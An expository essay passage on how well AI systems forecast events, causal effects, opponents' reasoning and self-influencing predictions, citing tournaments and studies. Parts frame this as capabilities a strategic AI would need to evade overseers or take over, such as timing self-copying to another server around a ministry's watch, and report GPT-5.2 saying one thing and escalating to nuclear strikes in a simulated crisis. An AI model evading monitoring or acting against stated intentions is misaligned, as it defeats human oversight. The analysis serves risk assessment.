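The professionals have led the bots in every season, and in three of the first four their lead was larger than chance would easily explain. It then almost vanished. The spring result, based on 99 questions, is compatible with anything from a bot deficit of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, so we can't tell which side was better that season. Four of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

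Wilson's analysis also shows a limit to combining forecasts, because enough weak forecasters make the median less accurate. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for a team of the best ten.

The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 developing the winning bot, which beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

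The cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals, because the people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters. Its scoring also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which favors a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. But together with the last two seasons against the professionals, the cup makes it hard to believe that humans have a large lead on questions that resolve within a few months.

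### The market price as a rival

A person can find errors in an AI's forecast without being a superforecaster if a prediction market has a price for the event. Dominus analysed 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. The Cassi entry and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 when tested individually.

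This is a demanding test, because the score uses the price on the day forecasts are due, while the price in the entrants' prompts was ten days older and slightly less accurate. Dominus calculates that copying the older price would have earned 70.9 on the leaderboard's 100-point scale, on which always saying 50% earns 50. About three-quarters of the entries scored no higher than 70.9. FRI's own simple models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they typically did worse than copying it would have.

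Good Judgment suspects that leading systems mostly repackage market prices, and points out that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was given. Dominus is more cautious, because a forecast can be close to a price without being copied from it. The superforecasters could also see the market price when they made their forecasts.

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted American interest rate decisions as well as the market but no better. The system's written reasoning relied heavily on market trackers. The company adds that superforecasters were certain of a rate cut in September 2025, while the market put the probability in the low 90s. They were right, but a 92% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of only 0.0064, so one such case is weak evidence that they were better than the market.

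Some AI forecasters have made money by betting against market prices. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a startup, gained 6% in about three months on an initial $100,000 at the prediction market Kalshi, and that a developer behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and anyone who ranks that high among so many traders probably had some luck as well as skill.

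These profits are consistent with Dominus's figures, because a gambler can choose to bet only where she thinks the price is wrong, while ForecastBench scores a system on every question. About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where there is little to gain. A strategic AI can be as selective about which events its plans depend on. But an observer with access to market prices would find many errors in most of these systems' forecasts, so they wouldn't look omniscient to her.

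### Why a planner needs causal forecasts

All these contests reward forecasters for predicting what will happen, but a planner has to predict what would happen if it acted. A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event given that we observe another. A *causal forecast* is the probability of one event if someone brings about another without changing other causes.

Consider a country where crises occur 20% of the time. An emergency law passes in 80% of crises and in 10% of calm periods. Governments fall in 50% of crises and 5% of calm periods, whether or not the law passes. In a thousand periods we would expect these numbers:

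| | Periods | Law passes | Government then falls | No law | Government then falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 200 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Calm | 800 | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 240 | 84 | 760 | 56 |

After the law passes, the government falls in 84 of 240 cases, or 35%. Without the law, it falls in 56 of 760, or 7%. Both percentages are correct conditional forecasts, but the law has no effect on whether the government falls, as either of the first two rows shows. Governments fall more often after it passes only because crises cause both the law and the fall.

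An AI that wanted to bring the government down, and took 35% and 7% for the effects of its choice, would work hard to get the law passed. To find the real effect, it has to change how it weights the two kinds of period. The conditional forecast is

P(fall | law) = P(fall | law, crisis) × P(crisis | law) + P(fall | law, calm) × P(calm | law).

Two-thirds of the periods with the law are crises, so this gives 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.05 × 1/3 = 35%. But if the AI forces the law through regardless of conditions, the law no longer tells us anything about whether there is a crisis, and crises remain as common as before. The causal forecast, written with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do* to mark an intervention, is

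P(fall | do(law)) = P(fall | law, crisis) × P(crisis) + P(fall | law, calm) × P(calm).

This comes to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 14%, the same as for blocking the law. An AI that blocked the law to protect the government would also get a worse result than it expected, a 14% risk instead of 7%.

The AI could not detect this mistake from its forecasting record. As long as it only watched, its forecasts of 35% and 7% would be perfectly calibrated and would score better than a rival's constant forecast of 14%.

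### Getting from conditional to causal

In a later article on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander passes on a suggestion from researchers at FRI. An AI could make conditional forecasts for every combination of many background variables, then compare cases that differ only in the law. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask of a person but feasible for a machine. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

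The method requires the right variables, measured well. Suppose the AI can't observe crises directly but has an indicator that is right 90% of the time in both crises and calm periods. If it compares only periods with the same indicator reading, and weights the readings by how common they are, it estimates a 22% risk with the law and 9% without. This adjustment removes only about half of the false effect, because among periods with the same indicator reading, those with the law are still more likely to be crises.

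Adding variables can also make the estimate worse. Suppose an emergency law provoked protests that brought down governments. An AI that compared only periods with equally large protests would miss the law's effect. It needs some idea of what causes what before it can choose which variables to hold fixed.

An experiment avoids these difficulties. An AI that randomly sends each of thousands of people one of two messages can compare the responses, because chance alone decided who got which. But it can't test an emergency law this way, because that would require passing the law in many randomly chosen months.

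There is little evidence on how well AI systems do at either kind of forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, FRI tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional question was. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Cassi, by contrast, says it is confident in its own system's conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, but the company's statement is not a test result.

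### Replaying a world

Causal forecasts are hard to check because only one of the two possible histories takes place. We can't observe whether the director who signed after getting a letter would have signed without it. FRI's researchers avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build cities, trade and go to war. The researchers can save a game, change one thing, and play on from the same point as often as they like.

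In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), computer players start a game, and the researchers stop it at a certain turn and convert the position into a written report. A forecaster reads the report and answers questions about later turns, such as whether the Romans will have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. For a causal question, the researchers continue the game repeatedly, with and without an intervention, and compare how often the event happens. If the event's true probability is about 14% either way, the estimated difference from a thousand games of each kind would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

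So far this is mainly a demonstration. *ForecastBench-Sim* has too few causal questions for a full test, and its computer players follow fixed rules, so skill in the game may not carry over to adaptive, human-like opponents. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which uses the same game, warns that good scores do not validate policy advice for human societies. Freeciv can still show whether a system confuses the two kinds of forecast. A system that answers 35% when thousands of replays give 14% has made the same mistake as in the emergency law example, even though the game's Romans differ from a real cabinet.

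Researchers can use the same setting to study sudden breaks, such as conquests and changes of regime. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) claims that more capable models forecast worse when it matters most. In the failure it describes, a model extrapolates a real regularity and is too confident that it will last. If the claim holds outside the game, an AI's good record in quiet times could mislead its observers and planners about how it would do in a crisis.

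### Years ahead

The Metaculus Cup covers events up to about four months ahead, and the questions in Metaculus's spring contest resolved within five months. The preparations in Bostrom's takeover scenario could last much longer. Skilled people can forecast further ahead than others. In 2015, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Nobody has yet measured how reliably AI can forecast years ahead, because capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have the advantage at that range.

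Researchers could avoid the wait by testing an AI on past events, but then they have to make sure it doesn't already have the answers. Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leak. In *feature leakage*, the information given to the system includes material from after the forecast date, such as a news page that was later updated. In *parametric leakage*, the model learned the outcome during training. Li and colleagues note from earlier research that telling a model to ignore what it learned is not a safeguard.

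Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as asking an AI with no knowledge of modern events to forecast them. A model trained only on old texts would meet that condition, but it would have much less training data than today's models, so a poor result might be weak evidence of what current systems could do.

### Underestimating AI progress

Astral Codex Ten reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would within the year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The blog counts this forecast among their failures.

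Their forecasts about AI forecasting also look slow. In a survey that FRI published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench human baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Five months later, FRI announced that AI had likely reached parity. The superforecasters may still prove close, since matching the baseline falls short of beating it, but the public's date already looks far too late.

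Some forecasters see no special problem in a long list of misses, because it might amount to a single piece of bad luck. Events that get a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time, and advances in AI tend to arrive together. If ten such events were independent, five or more would happen only about once in 16,000 tries. If all ten depended on the same advance, they would all happen one time in twenty.

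The other explanation is that the usual forecasting method suits AI badly. Good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, and Metaculus's prompt encourages this by recommending extra weight on the status quo. In AI, people who reasoned from a general idea, such as the steady gains from larger models and more computing power, have done better. Telling a forecasting system to adopt their view doesn't seem to work. FRI's researchers told Alexander that the system then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the view implies.

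A strategic AI would need to forecast AI progress accurately, because the people it planned around would be using other AI systems to watch it and make their own forecasts. If it underestimated how fast those systems would improve, as most forecasters have, its opponents would be better equipped than it had planned for. Outsiders could also notice this error. Anyone who saw in 2025 that experts tended to underestimate AI progress could have improved on their forecasts for 2026 by making the predicted dates earlier, without knowing anything else about AI.

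## Reasoning about what others expect

A ministry that expects an AI to copy itself to another server on Friday night will have engineers watching that night. An AI that foresees this will choose another night, and a ministry that foresees that will watch on other nights too. Each side's best move depends on what it thinks the other side expects.

A player's *order of reasoning* is the number of nested steps of the form "she thinks that I think" that they use. *Logic in the Lab* (Verbrugge, 2013) counts reasoning about plain facts as order zero, and each higher order is reasoning about someone's thinking at the order below. For example, "Bob knows that Alice knows that he wrote a novel under a pseudonym" is a second-order thought. Economists call the same count *level k*.

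### Guessing two thirds of the average

In a well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A zero-order player ignores the others and picks at random, so a crowd of such players averages 50. A first-order player expects that average and picks 33. A second-order player expects everyone else to pick 33 and picks 22, and the next order picks 15. Each number is the *best response* to the one before, meaning the action that pays most given what one expects the others to do. In a large group, a player of order k picks

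50 × (2/3)ᵏ,

which shrinks towards 0 as k grows. If everyone picks 0, two thirds of the average is also 0, and nobody can do better by switching. That makes it an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own alone. To get there by reasoning, a player has to assume that everyone is rational, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on forever.

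Real players stop reasoning much sooner. In experiments that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, students' first guesses averaged about 37, so the target was between 24 and 25. The equilibrium answer missed it by more than 24, and the second-order guess of 22 by less than 3. When the same groups played again, their guesses fell, and so did the winning number. To win, a player has to estimate how far the others will reason in that round and then go one step further.

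Zero is a bad guess only if the group is large enough. With two players, the target is a third of the sum of their guesses and the midpoint between the guesses is half the sum, so the target is always nearer the lower guess and 0 can't lose. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this two-player version, in which a model can answer 0 without predicting how far people reason. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played in threes, with ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 as the other two players. Both models, now very old, picked 50, as if they had made no prediction about the other players. Any lower guess, including 0, would have beaten them.

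### Matching pennies

Reasoning further doesn't always lead towards a single answer. In *matching pennies*, Nina and Tom each show one side of a coin. Nina wins a point from Tom if the coins match, and he wins a point from her if they differ. Suppose Tom shows heads with probability q. Nina's average winnings per round are

heads: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

tails: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

If q is above one half, Nina should show heads every time. But then Tom should show tails every time, so Nina should switch to tails, and Tom should switch back to heads. This cycle stops only when q is one half, because heads and tails then earn Nina the same. By the same argument, Nina must also show heads half the time. Both are then playing a *mixed strategy*, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. This pair of 50/50 strategies is the game's only equilibrium.

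If Nina shows heads with probability p, her average winnings are

(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

which is zero whenever either player is at one half. So if Tom tosses his coin fairly, even a perfect model of Tom is worth nothing to Nina. Her best forecast is 50% every round, which earns her nothing. If he shows heads 60% of the time, she can earn 0.2 points a round by always showing heads, at least until he notices.

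Tossing the coin has a cost for Tom too, because it stops him from exploiting any habits Nina has. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, describe a programming competition in rock-paper-scissors, where the same logic applies. Random play earned only an average score. The champion in 2000 looked for regularities in its opponent's moves while allowing for the possibility that the opponent was doing the same to it. (People who deliberately try to be random are usually bad at it.)

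In games like these, thinking further than the opponent can also backfire. Suppose a zero-order player keeps playing rock, and each higher-order player chooses whatever beats the player one order below.

| Player's order | Expects | Plays | Result against the zero-order player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Wins |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | Loses |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Ties |
| 4 | Rock | Paper | Wins |

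The second-order player loses to someone who isn't thinking at all, because it assumes she has taken a step of reasoning that she hasn't. An AI that could reason to the hundredth order would still need to know which order to use against a given opponent.

### What another step costs and earns

Each extra order also makes the model of the opponent bigger. Suppose an AI is planning around ten officials and needs to estimate whether each one believes a certain rumour, which takes ten estimates. Each official also has a view about whether the other nine and the AI believe it, which adds 100 more, and the next order adds 1,000. The evidence also gets thinner, since an official's emails may show what she believes but will rarely show what she thinks a colleague thinks she believes.

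The growth is noticeable even with one opponent and two possible moves. In a hide-and-seek study described below, Xie, Zhao and Wilson used simulated players that learn from each round. Describing a zero-order player's state of mind takes two numbers. A first-order player takes 13, because it has to represent an opponent that learns, and a second-order player takes 37, because it also has to work out which kind of learner it faces.

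De Weerd and colleagues measured how much the extra steps help by having simulated players of different orders compete in four games. Three were versions of rock-paper-scissors. In the fourth, each player had five tokens worth 1 to 5 and bid one per round, so using a high token early left less to bid later. In all four games, first-order and second-order players clearly beat opponents who used fewer steps. A third order added much less. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), the same researchers also found diminishing returns beyond the second order in simulated trading, where the players weren't strictly opposed.

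A third step of reasoning helps mainly against an opponent who uses two, and people often don't. Verbrugge notes that both children and adults struggle with second-order reasoning in games. An AI facing an ordinary person may therefore gain little from reasoning many steps deep.

That could change once people realise what they are facing. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) describes an experiment in which people negotiated repeatedly with a computer player without knowing what it was. They used second-order reasoning much more often when the computer also used it. A planner that judges people's depth of reasoning by their dealings with simpler opponents may underestimate how deeply they will reason when dealing with the planner itself.

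### GPT-5 against opponents of known depth

To test whether language models can adjust their depth of reasoning, researchers need opponents whose depth they know. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used algorithms as these opponents in two games. The participants were 251 people and 2,099 "agents", each a separate run of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The large number of runs makes the averages precise, but they cover only four kinds of model.

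The first was an *inspection game*, which resembles matching pennies. An employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if an inspection is coming and by shirking if it isn't. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a second-order algorithm that tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for how its past inspections would affect the employee's expectations. The human players thought they were facing another person.

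Some models played in two ways. They either simply chose, or had to predict the employer's move before choosing.

| Player | Average payoff when simply choosing | Average payoff when predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| People | 27.3 | – |

GPT-5 wasn't detectably different from people, and neither was GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. Predicting first could raise earnings even when the predictions were poor. Gemini's predictions were less accurate than a coin toss, but it still earned far more than it did without predicting. Without the instruction to predict, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, which made them easy for the employer to catch. The instruction may have helped partly by stopping models from repeating the same choice.

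In the second game, rock-paper-scissors, each opponent was an algorithm of order 0, 1 or 2. Each match lasted 40 rounds, and a win was again worth one point. Sohail and colleagues relabelled the moves with arbitrary letters for the models, because models tend to favour some of the usual names. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three opponents. People's average score fell by about 0.03 points a round for each extra order the opponent used, and DeepSeek's fell by 0.23. GPT-5's rose by 0.06, and it was the only player to do better against higher-order opponents.

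Sohail and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate, from the players' choices, which order of reasoning each player used in each round. By this estimate, GPT-5 tended to reason exactly one step further than its opponent against all three opponents. People did so reliably against the zero-order opponent, only partly against the first-order one, and not at all against the second-order one.

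This is good evidence that GPT-5 adapted, but it had an advantage over the people it was compared with. Its prompt showed the last ten rounds every time, while people had to remember them and had three seconds to choose. The estimated orders are also uncertain, because in 45% of rounds no order was clearly the most likely under the fitted model. Players who seemed to use the right order more often didn't reliably score higher. All three opponents followed fixed rules, so a player could predict even the deepest one by spotting the pattern in its moves.

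### Does the model know what its opponent expects?

A high score doesn't show whether a player knows what its opponent believes. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) tested this directly with a repeated game of hide-and-seek that has the same payoffs as matching pennies. Each player chooses one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The opponents were simulated learners of order 0, 1 and 2. Because the researchers knew the learners' update rules, they could look up exactly what an opponent expected and how likely it was to choose each place.

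In one test, GPT-5.4 made decisions based on records of six matches, with a prompt that contained either its own estimate of what the opponent expected it to do or the opponent's true expectation. It chose the better place in 36 of 54 decisions (67%) with its own estimates and in 52 of 54 (96%) with the true expectations. Its typical error in forecasting the probability of the opponent's next move also fell, from about 21 percentage points to 12. True expectations led to much better choices than expectations taken from other matches, so GPT-5.4 was using the specific expectation it was given.

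A player who knows what its opponent expects can skip most of the reasoning. Suppose GPT-5.4 is hiding and learns that the seeker thinks there is a 70% chance it will hide on the left. The seeker will probably look on the left, so GPT-5.4 should hide on the right. This takes one step of reasoning, no matter how many steps the seeker took to reach 70%.

GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had to infer the opponent's expectation from play. In another 24 matches, its estimates of what the opponent expected were typically off by about 16 percentage points, while answering "50%" every time would have been off by only 11. Having to state the opponent's belief first didn't clearly improve its forecasts of the opponent's next move, which were typically off by 24 points.

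Some of that error came from a poor model of the opponent, because GPT-5.4 didn't extract all the information in the record. A predictor that Xie and colleagues had trained on other matches was given the same history and was typically off by 14 points. That predictor had already been trained on these kinds of opponent, and GPT-5.4 might also improve with practice. After the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, on examples that included some with no description of the opponent, its error without the description fell by about a third.

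The main difficulty was working out from a few moves what kind of reasoning had produced them, rather than doing the nested calculation. When GPT-5.4 had the opponent's exact rules and kept its own running record of the opponent's state, it got the probability of the next move right to within a tenth of a percentage point in 52 of 54 cases. o3 had the same difficulty in the persuasion game, where it did well against the rational bot only when it could see the bot's information and preferences.

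### Why GPT-5 looks better in one study than GPT-5.4 does in the other

The studies measured different things, which explains most of the apparent conflict between the finding that GPT-5 could read its opponents and the finding that the later GPT-5.4 could not.

Sohail and colleagues mainly measured winnings, and a player can win with inaccurate forecasts. If an opponent will go left with probability 80%, a seeker who forecasts 51% makes the same choice as one who forecasts 80%, so the first seeker's 29-point error doesn't affect her score. Xie and colleagues counted that error. Their standard was also harder to meet than it sounds, because their opponents' expectations were usually close to 50%, so a forecaster who always says 50% is hard to beat.

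The estimates of reasoning depth in the rock-paper-scissors study don't show that GPT-5 tracked beliefs either, because Sohail and colleagues inferred GPT-5's reasoning from its choices, and a simple association between moves and replies could have produced the same choices. Picking one of three levels is also a much coarser task than estimating a probability that changes every round.

The tasks also differed. GPT-5 had 40 or 150 rounds to learn about an opponent, while the recorded matches used to test GPT-5.4's beliefs lasted ten rounds. GPT-5's choices also influenced its opponent, so it could settle into a pattern that worked, whereas GPT-5.4's answers could not change a recorded match. Xie and colleagues did have GPT-5.4 play live, but with extended reasoning off, while GPT-5 had it on. When GPT-5.4 had to write down its view of the opponent before each move, its average score as hider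 against the second-order opponent rose by 9 points per 50-round match. Its average score as seeker rose by 1.7 points, which could be chance.

These differences explain how both results can be right, but we can't tell how much each one contributes, because nobody has run both tests on the same model with the same opponents. The safest conclusion is that strong models can do better than people in fast, repeated games against rule-following opponents, but that this success is poor evidence that they know what those opponents think. For many purposes, an AI only needs to predict whether something is more likely than not. It needs an accurate probability when the possible gains and losses are unequal. For example, a burglar who would gain a little from an empty house and lose a lot from an occupied one cares whether the chance that someone is home is 2% or 40%, even though both are below 50%.

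### Forecasting a rival in a nuclear crisis

The opponents in both studies kept to one method throughout a match. Opponents who can change their approach are harder to forecast, and theorems limit how well two players can learn to predict each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) try to predict their opponents in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, mostly against one another, and each played one match against a copy of itself.

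On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. Payne scored the possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with tactical nuclear strikes starting at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident was told about it.

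In the nine games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 also tended to expect less aggression than it faced. These averages don't cleanly rank the models, because each was forecasting different rivals, and a rival that usually does what it announces is easier to predict than an erratic one. GPT-5.2 and Claude did what they announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time.

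Without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games and GPT-5.2 lost all four. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six games out of eight and Claude won two out of six. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games but became far more willing to escalate when it was losing and time was running out. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

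GPT-5.2's rivals didn't foresee its late escalation. In one game, GPT-5.2 hadn't carried out a nuclear threat, and Claude, well ahead on turn 11 of 12, took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast a conventional mobilisation on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Gemini couldn't have predicted the accident, but its forecast was badly wrong even without it.

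Payne argues that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. That would be second-order reasoning, because GPT-5.2 would have been acting on what Gemini expected of it. But GPT-5.2's stated reason for the strike was to force a halt before time ran out, so it may have responded only to the deadline. In either case, Gemini could have forecast better by considering what GPT-5.2 would do once restraint meant certain defeat. Instead, it relied on the pattern of earlier turns, even though in another game it had noted that such a pattern might hide preparations for a strike.

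GPT-5.2 made a different mistake about Claude. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to Claude's poor understanding or control of its own behaviour. Payne thinks Claude did this deliberately, and that GPT-5.2 missed it because it assumed Claude also valued consistency.

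There were only 21 games, none with human players, so the results can't show how accurately a model would forecast a real government. But average error can be a poor measure of danger, because the timing of a mistake also matters. Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2 on the final turn, when Gemini could no longer replan.

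## Forecasts that change the behaviour they describe

A machine could plan around all of humanity only if its forecasts stayed accurate when it acted on them. But people may hear a forecast, or notice someone acting on it, and change their plans. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the activity it described.

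A *self-fulfilling* forecast helps to bring about what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true (Biggs, 2011, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*). For example, a bank that overestimates an applicant's risk of default may charge her a high interest rate, and the higher repayments may push her into default. A *self-defeating* forecast makes its own outcome less likely. If a traffic app predicts a clear road, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

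Election forecasts may move voters towards the leading party or towards the trailing one. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies disagree about how strong these effects are. A forecast of near-certain victory may also keep the predicted winner's supporters at home.

Self-fulfilling forecasts make a forecaster look better than she is. In a simple model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), publishing a forecast f moves the event's true probability from p to

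αf + (1 − α)p,

where α measures how much influence the forecast has. If the true probability is 40%, the forecast is 60% and α is one half, the probability becomes 50%, and the forecaster's error shrinks from 20 points to 10. If α were 1, every forecast she published would be exactly right. An observer who didn't know about her influence would credit her with foresight.

### A forecast that comes true once published

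Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, both replied to Morgenstern in 1954. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a simple version of their shared result in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of later work. If people react continuously to a published forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then at least one forecast would come true if published.

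Let x be a published forecast of turnout and R(x) the turnout that follows, both between 0 and 1. Because turnout can't be below 0 or above 1, the gap R(x) − x can't be negative when x = 0 or positive when x = 1. If R is continuous, the gap must therefore be zero for at least one forecast x, and that forecast comes true because R(x) = x. Mathematicians call such an x a *fixed point*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

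Imagine a town where people are less inclined to vote when they expect many others to, so that turnout is

R(x) = 0.8 − 0.5x.

A forecast of 80% produces a turnout of only 40%. The self-consistent forecast solves x = 0.8 − 0.5x, which gives about 53.3%. A forecaster who doesn't know the formula can still reach it by publishing the latest turnout as her next forecast. Starting from 80%, her forecasts run 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and so on. Each error is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction.

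In a second town, people react more strongly:

R(x) = 1.2 − 1.2x,

with turnout capped at 100%. The self-consistent forecast is now 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%. But if the forecaster starts close by, at 0.5, the same method gives 0.6, 0.48, 0.624 and 0.451. Each error is 1.2 times the last, and her forecasts end up swinging between 0 and 100%. The 1954 result guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but not that repeated correction will find it.

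A different kind of correction works here. If she moves only halfway from her old forecast to the turnout she observes, she goes from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.545. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that when the reaction is a straight line, three successive forecasts x₀, x₁ and x₂ are enough to calculate the answer:

b = (x₂ − x₁)/(x₁ − x₀), x* = (x₁ − b x₀)/(1 − b).

With 0.5, 0.6 and 0.48, the slope b is −1.2 and x* is 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545. This is the right answer, even though the forecasts are moving away from it. However, the calculation assumes that only the forecast changed between rounds. Elections are usually years apart, and the town may react differently by the next one.

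### When people react in jumps

Continuity is a reasonable assumption for a large crowd. Each voter may have some forecast at which she stays home, but if these thresholds vary, a slightly higher forecast keeps only a few more people home. The assumption is much less reasonable for a single office that follows a rule, because its response can jump at one threshold.

Consider a ministry that sends extra police whenever the published probability of a riot is 50% or more. The police always prevent the riot, and without them it always happens. Every forecast of 50% or more is then followed by a quiet day and every lower forecast by a riot, so no forecast is right. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use an example of the same form, in which a forecaster who keeps publishing the last outcome alternates between 1 and 0 forever. (A person determined to falsify every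 forecast about herself would produce the same pattern on purpose.)

Rules that use a forecast to decide who gets help are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. Pupils just below the cut-off graduate much more often than pupils just above it.

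Economists have disagreed about how widely the 1954 result applies. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who conclude that it rarely does, because social reactions aren't continuous. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg still argued, in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), that most self-defeating forecasts could be replaced by at least one correct forecast. Whether the result applies to a planner depends largely on whether it is predicting a crowd or a few officials who act only when a threshold is crossed.

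A forecaster can cope with jumps by randomising. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can stay calibrated however people react. In the riot example, the forecaster could publish 49.9% on a random half of days and 50% on the rest. Riots would then happen on half of all days, and anyone who rounded the forecasts to the nearest percentage point would find them perfectly calibrated. Perdomo points out that someone studying such a record might think the forecaster was good at predicting events and had no influence on them.

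But a woman who knows the ministry's rule can predict every outcome correctly, because a riot always follows a forecast of 49.9% and a quiet day always follows a forecast of 50%. Her Brier score is 0, while the forecaster's is about 0.25.

### Models that shape their own data

The turnout forecast is a single public number, but a machine-learning model usually makes a separate prediction for each person, and institutions act on those predictions. Perdomo and colleagues coined the term *performative prediction* for cases where the forecast, or action taken on it, changes the outcomes.

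In their framework, θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The model's average loss in use is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters affect this loss through both the forecasts and the data. Developers usually deal with changing data by *retraining*, which means fitting a new model to the data that appeared while the last one was in use. A model is *stable* if it is already the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. A model is *optimal* if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is measured on the data it produces.

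An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how these can differ. For one kind of case, a model forecasts 0.5 + θ and the event then happens with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a bolder forecast makes the event more likely. (The other kind of case is the mirror image.)

| Model | θ | Forecast | Actual probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

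The optimal model overstates the probability but gets a better Brier score than an accurate model would, because its forecast makes the event more certain. The Brier score favours accurate forecasts only if they don't affect the event.

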